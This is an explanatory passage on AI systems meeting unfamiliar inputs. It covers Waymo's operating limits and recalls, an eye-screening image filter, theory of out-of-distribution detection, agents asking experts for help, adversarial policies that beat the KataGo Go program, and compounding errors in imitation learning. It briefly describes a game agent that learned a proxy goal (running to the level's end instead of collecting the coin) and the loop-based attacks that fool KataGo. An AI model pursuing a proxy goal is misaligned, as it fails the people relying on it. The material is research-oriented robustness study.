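The written limit for a driverless car is its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the usual definition, from the engineering association SAE International, under which the limits can concern the environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, a domain might allow city streets in light rain but exclude snow and freeways.

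ISO (2023), the international standards body, distinguishes this domain from the "target operational domain", which is everything the car may meet where it operates. The target domain is close to the deployment distribution. The design domain is not quite the same as the training distribution because it is a specification, and engineers may have trained the car on much more than it lists, or on too little of what it lists. According to the ISO standard, no practical specification will cover everything that can happen in the target domain, so cars should carry out a fallback manoeuvre when they leave the specified conditions.

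A car held to certain conditions has to detect when it has left them. This is easy for a boundary on a map, because the car knows its position and its route planner can keep to streets inside the boundary. Operators can follow the weather through forecasts. But the car has to recognise a flooded lane or a row of cones with its own sensors and software, which can fail on unfamiliar inputs like any other part of the system. The ISO standard doesn't cover how to monitor the conditions.

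The fallback should end in what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes its system as Level 4 on SAE's scale, meaning the car does all the driving within its domain and reaches a safe stop without a human driver. A system that can reach a minimal risk condition in only some of the situations that require it does not qualify as Level 4, according to CCAM Taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, which quotes the SAE standard. The standard is vaguer about what counts as a safe stop. Stanford CIS (2022) describes a proposal to rank stopping places, from an active traffic lane to the front of a hospital emergency department.

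### Failures inside the approved area

Most of the trouble in Waymo's official record for 2025 and 2026 happened on roads where its cars had permission to drive.

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars also have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, judged that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and by 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars.

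A stopped school bus is a familiar input, yet a change in one part of the software made an older feature misfire on it. The earlier calculation with invented numbers left out such failures because it treated familiar inputs as harmless. No limit on unfamiliar inputs would have prevented this one. The fix may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March.

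A flood in April 2026 exposed a different weakness, in how a car responded to a hazard it had detected. On a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the domain by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May the company also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

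Freeways were a recent addition to the domain, since Waymo began service on them only in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events on freeways in the spring of 2026. In six of them, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. In the other seven, all on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or did both. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, changed the software and resumed on 25 June.

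On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction zone. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

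### Limits on place and limits on events

Banning freeway driving will keep Waymo's cars out of freeway construction zones for as long as the ban lasts, but it won't prevent rare events on other roads. One of the November recalls followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions at an intersection and something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Police can direct traffic at any intersection. Restricting where cars drive lowers β, the maze experiments' term for the share of distinguishing situations in use, only if those situations are tied to particular places.

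A large fleet also meets rare events often. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Most human drivers would never encounter an event that happens once in a million miles, but Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 271 times.

Operators can turn some events into geographic limits if they act early enough. For example, they can mark scheduled roadworks on the cars' maps in advance. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter during a public safety incident, and that any car already inside must leave. This rule seems sensible, but someone has to notice the incident and draw the zone first, and a stalled car can't leave.

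The domain also tends to grow. In November 2025, the state approved a larger domain for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. A robotaxi company earns more by serving more places, so its written limit is a poor guarantee that use will stay narrow.

### When every car asks for help at once

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain, it can request advice from a person at a remote centre. This fallback came under strain on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco.

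Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a December power cut in San Francisco. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars sometimes asked for confirmation first, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

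Each of those requests may have been reasonable, but they caused trouble because they came at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. Seventeen people working without a break can just about keep up. If a power cut makes every car request help once every five minutes, the company needs 200 people. These numbers are made up, but any help desk sized for ordinary days has this problem, because whatever makes one car request help may make all of them do so.

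The delays can also compound. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car separately. Smith adds that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for advice, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, one level below Waymo's own classification.

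Waymo's solution was to tell the whole fleet about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark intersections without first requesting confirmation. After 7,000 crossings, this change is probably right, but it removes a check that might have caught an intersection where the four-way-stop rule was wrong.

Even when a car stops and requests human help, as a cautious system should, the answer can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

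### The safety figures

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. Waymo compares the crash rate over its driverless miles through June 2026 with human crash rates on similar surface streets in the same cities, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
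| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The company did this analysis itself, but used crash reports that the law requires and that other researchers can check. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

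The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had some of its worst problems. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Crash counts also miss some kinds of harm, such as when a car holds up an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

Still, a system confined to a written set of conditions can be much safer than the people it replaces, even if it handles events within those conditions imperfectly. A company can also observe and correct most of the failures on record.

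### A filter for photographs of the eye

Google's eye-screening system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. When Google began testing the system in clinics in Thailand, the country had only about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures away, then waiting up to ten weeks for a result that the system could give in minutes.

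*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied the use of an eye-screening system in 11 clinics. The system checked the quality of each photograph before grading it, and rejected those with a little blur or a dark area even if it could have made a strong prediction from them. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 per cent.

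Only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken for taking photographs. Pupils stay small in bright light, which makes it harder to get a good picture. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they could read themselves.

The study's rules sent patients with refused images to an eye specialist, which could mean a trip to another hospital and time off work for someone with healthy eyes. For that reason, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. If each patient needed a readable image of both eyes, and each image had an independent 21 per cent chance of refusal, about 38 per cent of patients would have had at least one image refused. The real share was probably lower, because a bright room tends to spoil both images.

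The researchers later changed the rules so that specialists first reviewed the refused photographs alongside the patient's records, and patients travelled only if that review found a reason. The filter could stay strict because fewer refusals now led to a trip.

In a later, larger Thai trial of 7,651 patients, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues found that the system caught 91.4 per cent of cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8 per cent for specialists reading the same images (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, 2022). In 2024, Google licensed the system to partners in Thailand and India. The 21 per cent figure is therefore a past result for one version of the system in one group of clinics.

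An image-quality filter also catches only one kind of unfamiliar input. It would accept a sharp photograph of an eye with a rare disease that was missing from the training data.

### What a stricter filter costs

Any filter of this kind refuses some inputs that the system could have handled and lets through some that the system can't. A stricter filter lets through fewer inputs that the system can't handle, but refuses more that it could have.

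Suppose a clinic takes 10,000 photographs, of which 500 are of a kind that training did not cover. A loose filter rejects 2 per cent of the familiar photographs and 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. A medium filter rejects 10 per cent of the familiar and 85 per cent of the unfamiliar, and a strict one rejects 30 per cent and 97 per cent.

| Filter | Familiar photographs refused | Unfamiliar ones let through | Unfamiliar share of those accepted |
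|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 5% |
| Loose | 190 | 200 | 2.1% |
| Medium | 950 | 75 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 2,850 | 15 | 0.2% |

The best filter depends on how much worse it is to let through an unfamiliar photograph than to make a needless refusal. The medium filter is better than the loose one if letting through an unfamiliar photograph is more than about 6 times as bad. The strict filter is best only if it is more than about 32 times as bad.

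The rarer unfamiliar inputs are, the more familiar ones a filter refuses for each unfamiliar one it catches. If only 10 of the 10,000 photographs were unfamiliar, the medium filter would refuse 999 familiar ones to catch eight or nine unfamiliar ones. A robotaxi that stopped that readily at odd-looking intersections would stop too often to be useful as a taxi.

In the earlier calculation, narrow training did less harm than broad training only if operators cut the unfamiliar share of inputs from 20 per cent to below about 5.7 per cent. The medium filter would cut it to 4 per cent, but it would refuse a quarter of all inputs. The system could have handled some of those, amounting to 8 per cent of all inputs. That may be acceptable in a clinic with a specialist to fall back on. All of this assumes that unfamiliar inputs arrive by chance, but an opponent who can choose them will look for ones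 that the filter accepts.

### What theory allows a filter to detect

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, showed that if a classifier's chance of error on each input were known, the best filter would refuse to answer whenever that chance exceeded the harm of a refusal divided by the harm of an error. If an error is 20 times as harmful as a refusal, the classifier should answer only when its chance of error is below 5 per cent.

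A network's estimate of how likely it is to be right is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common type of network becomes almost completely confident as inputs move further from the training data in nearly any direction. The network divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend forever, so the top class's lead over the other classes' scores keeps growing as an input moves outward.

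Another idea is to train a second model on the familiar data and reject any input to which it gives a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs like those they were trained on. One reason is that the house-number pictures are smoother and vary less, which makes them easy for such models to predict, whatever the pictures show.

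Better detectors exist, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can work in every case. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a detector can't classify all of them correctly. The detector also learns only from familiar examples, so its training data are the same whichever kind of unfamiliar input turns up later. The paper identifies conditions under which detection can be learned, but the result means developers have to assume something about what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

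This is similar to the problem with the red doors. Suppose every training photograph came from one brand of camera, and a clinic buys another. Refusing the new pictures wastes time if the brand makes no difference to the diagnosis, but accepting them is dangerous if it does. We can't tell which is true from the old photographs, because they all came from the same brand.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove that for some families of classifiers, a learner can make few errors on new inputs while refusing few familiar ones, even if the new inputs are arbitrary. The learner needs a sample of the new inputs, but not the correct answers for them. A clinic could collect such a sample from its new camera in a week, but a driverless car company could not collect one before the first power cut of its kind.

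### Agents that ask an expert

An agent that declines to act can ask for help instead of stopping. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) tested this on CoinRun, the game where agents learn to run to the end of the level instead of going to the coin. Their agent could hand control to a supervisor when a situation seemed unfamiliar. They compared several rules for deciding when to ask, and asking consistently improved performance.

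With the rules based on its internal activity, however, the agent tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all, so a coin in a new place produced nothing unusual inside the network.

This limits how much asking for help can do about the more dangerous of the two failures. A confused agent may spread its choices over several actions, which a filter can detect, but an agent competently pursuing a proxy goal may not be unsure of anything. Some of Waymo's cars in the construction zones had a simpler version of this problem, since a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane has no reason to ask for help.

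In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study a harder version of the problem, in which the agent can't practise with the expert during training but must still decide when to hand over control in a new environment. The restriction is realistic because practice with human experts is expensive and a developer doesn't know in advance which situations will require an expert.

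In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) ask how much help an agent needs if some mistakes are irreparable. The agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round and tries to keep the product of those chances high. This product can be low even when the average is high. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through all of them.

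They prove that in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. If the expert's way of acting is simple enough to learn, the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls towards zero over time, while its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the expert's.

The good result depends on the agent's ability to apply what it learns to similar situations, so that it can act alone when a case is close to one the expert has handled and ask when it isn't. The cases have to be close in the respects that matter for safety. Two levels would have been nearly identical when compared by the CoinRun agent's internal activity, even if the coin was at the end of one and halfway along the other.

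## Go programs and imitation learners facing unfamiliar inputs inside a fixed task

A Go program can meet unfamiliar positions in use even though the board and the rules are the same as in training. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. These rules fit on a page, but they allow about 10^172 positions. A program can train on only a tiny share of them, and which ones it meets in use depends partly on its opponent.

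KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. For each position, its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. "Visits" measure the amount of search and are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

KataGo is stronger than any human in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes Shin as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

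### Beating KataGo without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see the numbers inside the network.

A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

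Training another adversary against the patched program exposed a weakness that was much harder to fix. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring, but for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

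The table gives this adversary's results against KataGo without the rule about passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. A single move at 10 million visits takes more than an hour on an expensive home computer.

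The adversary loses to amateurs, so ordinary ratings would not have revealed the danger. People can also use its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based bot on a public server, according to *Human games*. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The best player in the world had needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by ordinary means.

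### Why self-play left a gap

In Go, a group's liberties are the empty points next to its stones, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe. To judge whether a large group will survive, a player therefore has to count its liberties and eyes.

In *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector, suggests that the network learned a faulty way of counting. Roughly, it starts somewhere in a group and follows the stones in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until it runs out of stones. If the group forms a large loop, the count never ends and keeps including the same liberties. The network might count fifteen liberties for a ring that has five, and rate the group as safe when it is nearly dead. The developer calls this explanation an oversimplification, and it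 is a hypothesis, but it fits the sudden collapse in KataGo's estimates.

Such a method gives the right answer on more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games, so training does little to replace it with a harder one. The graph networks likewise relied on shortcuts because most of their training graphs were easy. The developer adds, in a comment under *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, that there are an enormous number of kinds of loop, with different sizes, eyes and surrounding groups. Self-play explores ordinary fights fairly well, but what the network learns from them does not seem to carry over to loops.

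Two other very strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo, and humans have since beaten both programs with the strategy.

KataGo's failure is a capability failure, even though the program has the search machinery that narrow training is supposed to discourage. Its programmers wrote the search and gave it the right objective, winning the game. The search also uses the exact rules, so it never mispredicts what a move does to the board. But it can't follow every line of play to the end, so it uses the network to choose which lines to explore and to estimate how good the resulting positions are. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search is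 unlikely to examine the moves that would save it. More visits help because the search eventually looks far enough ahead to find the capture. KataGo's objective is known for certain, unlike that of the learned search in the Sokoban agent, so its failure shows that a program can have the right goal and search a great deal and still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with loops, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary. But after further training against the new version, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

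Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network used by KataGo and similar programs. Convolutional networks build up a view of the board from small patches, so they might struggle with a loop that spans much of it, whereas a vision transformer can connect distant points directly. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defence. All three programs in the table used 65,536 visits per move.

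| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with loops (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences that added training cases made attacks harder, since the original adversary had won 82 per cent of games against an undefended KataGo that used about 15 times as much search. But none of the programs was as robust as a competent human player, who can easily learn to counter the attack.

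In the nine-round experiment, training KataGo against one adversary did little to protect it from the next. Each new version learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95 per cent of the time, but the next adversary then found a loop of a slightly different size or with a different group inside it. To a human, these variations look much alike and are about equally easy to answer. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent of games against the final version at 512 visits. It used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defended program's training. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, so more search gave better protection against that particular attack.

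Nine rounds of this training work much like minimax regret training in the maze games, where the guarantee depends on the adversary finding something close to the worst case. According to KataGo's developer, an adversary in Go probably finds one or two flaws more or less by chance and then exploits them, because nothing in its training pushes it to look for others. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

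One adversary found a flaw unrelated to loops. Tseng and colleagues call it the "gift" attack, because KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one back, but here Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits against the network from December 2023. The network's inputs included information about the rule, but the rule's exact form almost never affects the result of a game, so training did little to teach the network to use this information. The developer found that changing the rule made no difference to the network's predictions in these positions.

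Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since the vision transformer and the earlier programs were all trained that way. In self-play, the opponent has the same weaknesses, so it will rarely exploit a mistake that neither side can detect.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers may do better than either type of network alone. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this design to reduce the cyclic attack's estimated success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. However, the estimate was based on positions from 24 recorded games, and an adversary trained against the new network might find other loops. New adversaries beat KataGo after it had stopped losing to the old attack.

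*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still describes the exploits as a known imperfection of such programs. KataGo's training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the project has since released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against freshly trained adversaries. The change of architecture may not have solved the problem, given the earlier vision transformer's losses.

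Go programs can also fail on positions that no adversary sought out. All the modern programs that people tried on a famous problem from the old collection *Igo Hatsuyoron* failed to solve it. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a week of training in which about 70 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in that problem. Training for a week on each unusual case would be impractical for most programs, and someone had to identify this one first.

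Another approach is to change self-play so that it visits more of the positions the network misjudges. In chess, ordinary search tends to avoid a tricky position if a better move is available, so the network never learns to judge it correctly. *Search-contempt* (2025) alters the search that generates training games so that it steers towards such positions, adding them to the training data. This might also help in Go, but self-play would have to reach the rare loops before the network could learn to judge them correctly.

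### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A system can drift from its training distribution even when nobody is trying to beat it. This is a common problem in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the training data record what the expert did in each situation, and training raises the probability that the learner assigns to the expert's action.

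Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays near the middle of the lane. The recordings contain almost no examples of how to get back from the edge of the road. If the car steers slightly wrong and ends up there, it faces an out-of-distribution input. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further off course.

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell showed how much this can matter. Let ε be the learner's chance of a mistake at each step while it stays in situations the expert has shown, and let T be the number of steps. If a mistake did not affect later steps, the learner would make εT mistakes on average over the whole run.

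In the worst case, the learner never recovers, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is at most εt. Adding up all the steps gives

average cost = Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t] ≤ εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. The cost can therefore grow with the square of the length of the run.

| ε | T | Mistakes don't compound (εT) | Learner never recovers | Upper bound (εT²) |
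|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, compared with 1 if mistakes don't compound. The bound isn't informative here, because 100 is already the maximum for a run of 100 steps. But the exact worst-case average is 37, which is still very bad for a learner that copied the expert correctly 99 per cent of the time.

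Most systems fall somewhere in between. If the learner took about five steps to return to familiar situations after each mistake, the average cost would be roughly 5. A developer can't determine which of these cases applies from the error rate on the expert's recordings, because the recordings don't show what the learner does after a mistake. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, similarly notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success unless the demonstrations cover the situations the robot encounters.

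### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The developer trains a first version of the learner on the expert's recordings and lets it act. The expert then labels each situation it reached with the correct action. The developer adds these labeled examples to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. In the car example, the expert would now show how to steer back from the edge of the road.

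The gain comes from measuring ε, the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert, in the situations that the learner reaches itself. If that rate is 1 per cent for the final learner, it makes one mistake on average in 100 steps, regardless of where earlier mistakes led it. One mistake can still be serious if it sends the car over a cliff, but the learner has practised recovering from the mistakes that allow recovery. The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game, *Super Mario Bros.* and handwriting recognition, and it outperformed earlier methods in the two games.

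DAgger widens the training distribution only to situations the learner is likely to cause, which takes far fewer examples than covering every possible position on the road. A single rule such as "steer towards the middle of the lane" may handle both the old cases and the new ones. By the 2019 argument, this widening therefore need not add much pressure towards search, though nobody seems to have measured it.

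The method requires an expert who can judge strange situations. It also requires letting an unfinished system make mistakes, which is harmless in a racing game but can hurt people on a public road.

### When compounding is mild and when it is severe

The T² result is a worst case, and later work has found settings where it does not apply. A learner that chooses from a list of separate actions can match the expert exactly for many consecutive steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that, for such tasks, changing only the training loss may remove the extra error from longer runs.

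Steering angles and motor forces are harder to imitate because they are continuous, so the learner makes a small error at almost every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, which is worse than T². If a deviation of one millimetre grew by 10 per cent at each step, it would be about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100. This can happen even if the physical system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out when the expert is in control. The growth comes from feedback between the system and the learner's imperfect corrections.

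The same paper finds that training on expert data with good coverage avoids compounding errors even in unstable systems. For instance, the expert could deliberately start from slightly wrong positions and demonstrate how to recover. This gives some of DAgger's benefit without letting the partly trained learner take control.

Another remedy is to have the robot carry out several actions for each decision. With ten actions at a time, a run of 100 steps contains ten decisions, so there are fewer occasions for one error to feed into the next. But the robot responds more slowly if something changes mid-sequence. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), people often justify long action sequences by their effect on compounding errors.

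### Keeping use narrow when the rules are not enough

An imitation learner can fail even without an opponent, because its own actions can lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated. Self-play largely protects KataGo from this problem, since KataGo trains on positions that its own moves produce, but it lacks experience of opponents who play very differently. The share of unfamiliar inputs, called q in the earlier calculation with invented numbers, therefore depends on the learner's own actions or its opponent as well as on the task.

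An opponent can make q almost anything. Loops are so rare in natural games that a developer who sampled those games would conclude loops hardly matter, yet the adversary produces one in game after game. Written limits like those for driverless cars don't exclude these positions, because they are all legal. The match between Shin and KataGo shows that opponents also influence q in ordinary play. In the first game, an unusual early move by KataGo made a month of Shin's preparation useless. In the second, Shin followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board and left less room for surprises, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes.

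A narrow deployment therefore has to restrict who supplies the inputs as well as which inputs are allowed. KataGo is still an excellent tool for people analysing their own games, who have no reason to deceive it, but it would be a poor choice for playing strangers for money. Keeping its network secret would help only partly, since an attacker can develop a strategy against a public program and use it on a private one. Operators can also limit repeated attempts and investigate unusual losses, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning.

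Developers should limit how long the system runs without correction, because its own actions can cause it to drift. In the worst case for ε = 0.01, one run of 100 steps produces 37 mistakes on average. Ten runs of 10 steps produce about 5.3 in total if a person returns the system to a familiar situation after each run. Developers also need to test the system by letting it act, since its score on the expert's recordings doesn't cover the situations it creates for itself. Good results in these tests apply only to runs of similar length, because some mistakes, like that of the shield-collecting game agent, become serious only in longer runs.
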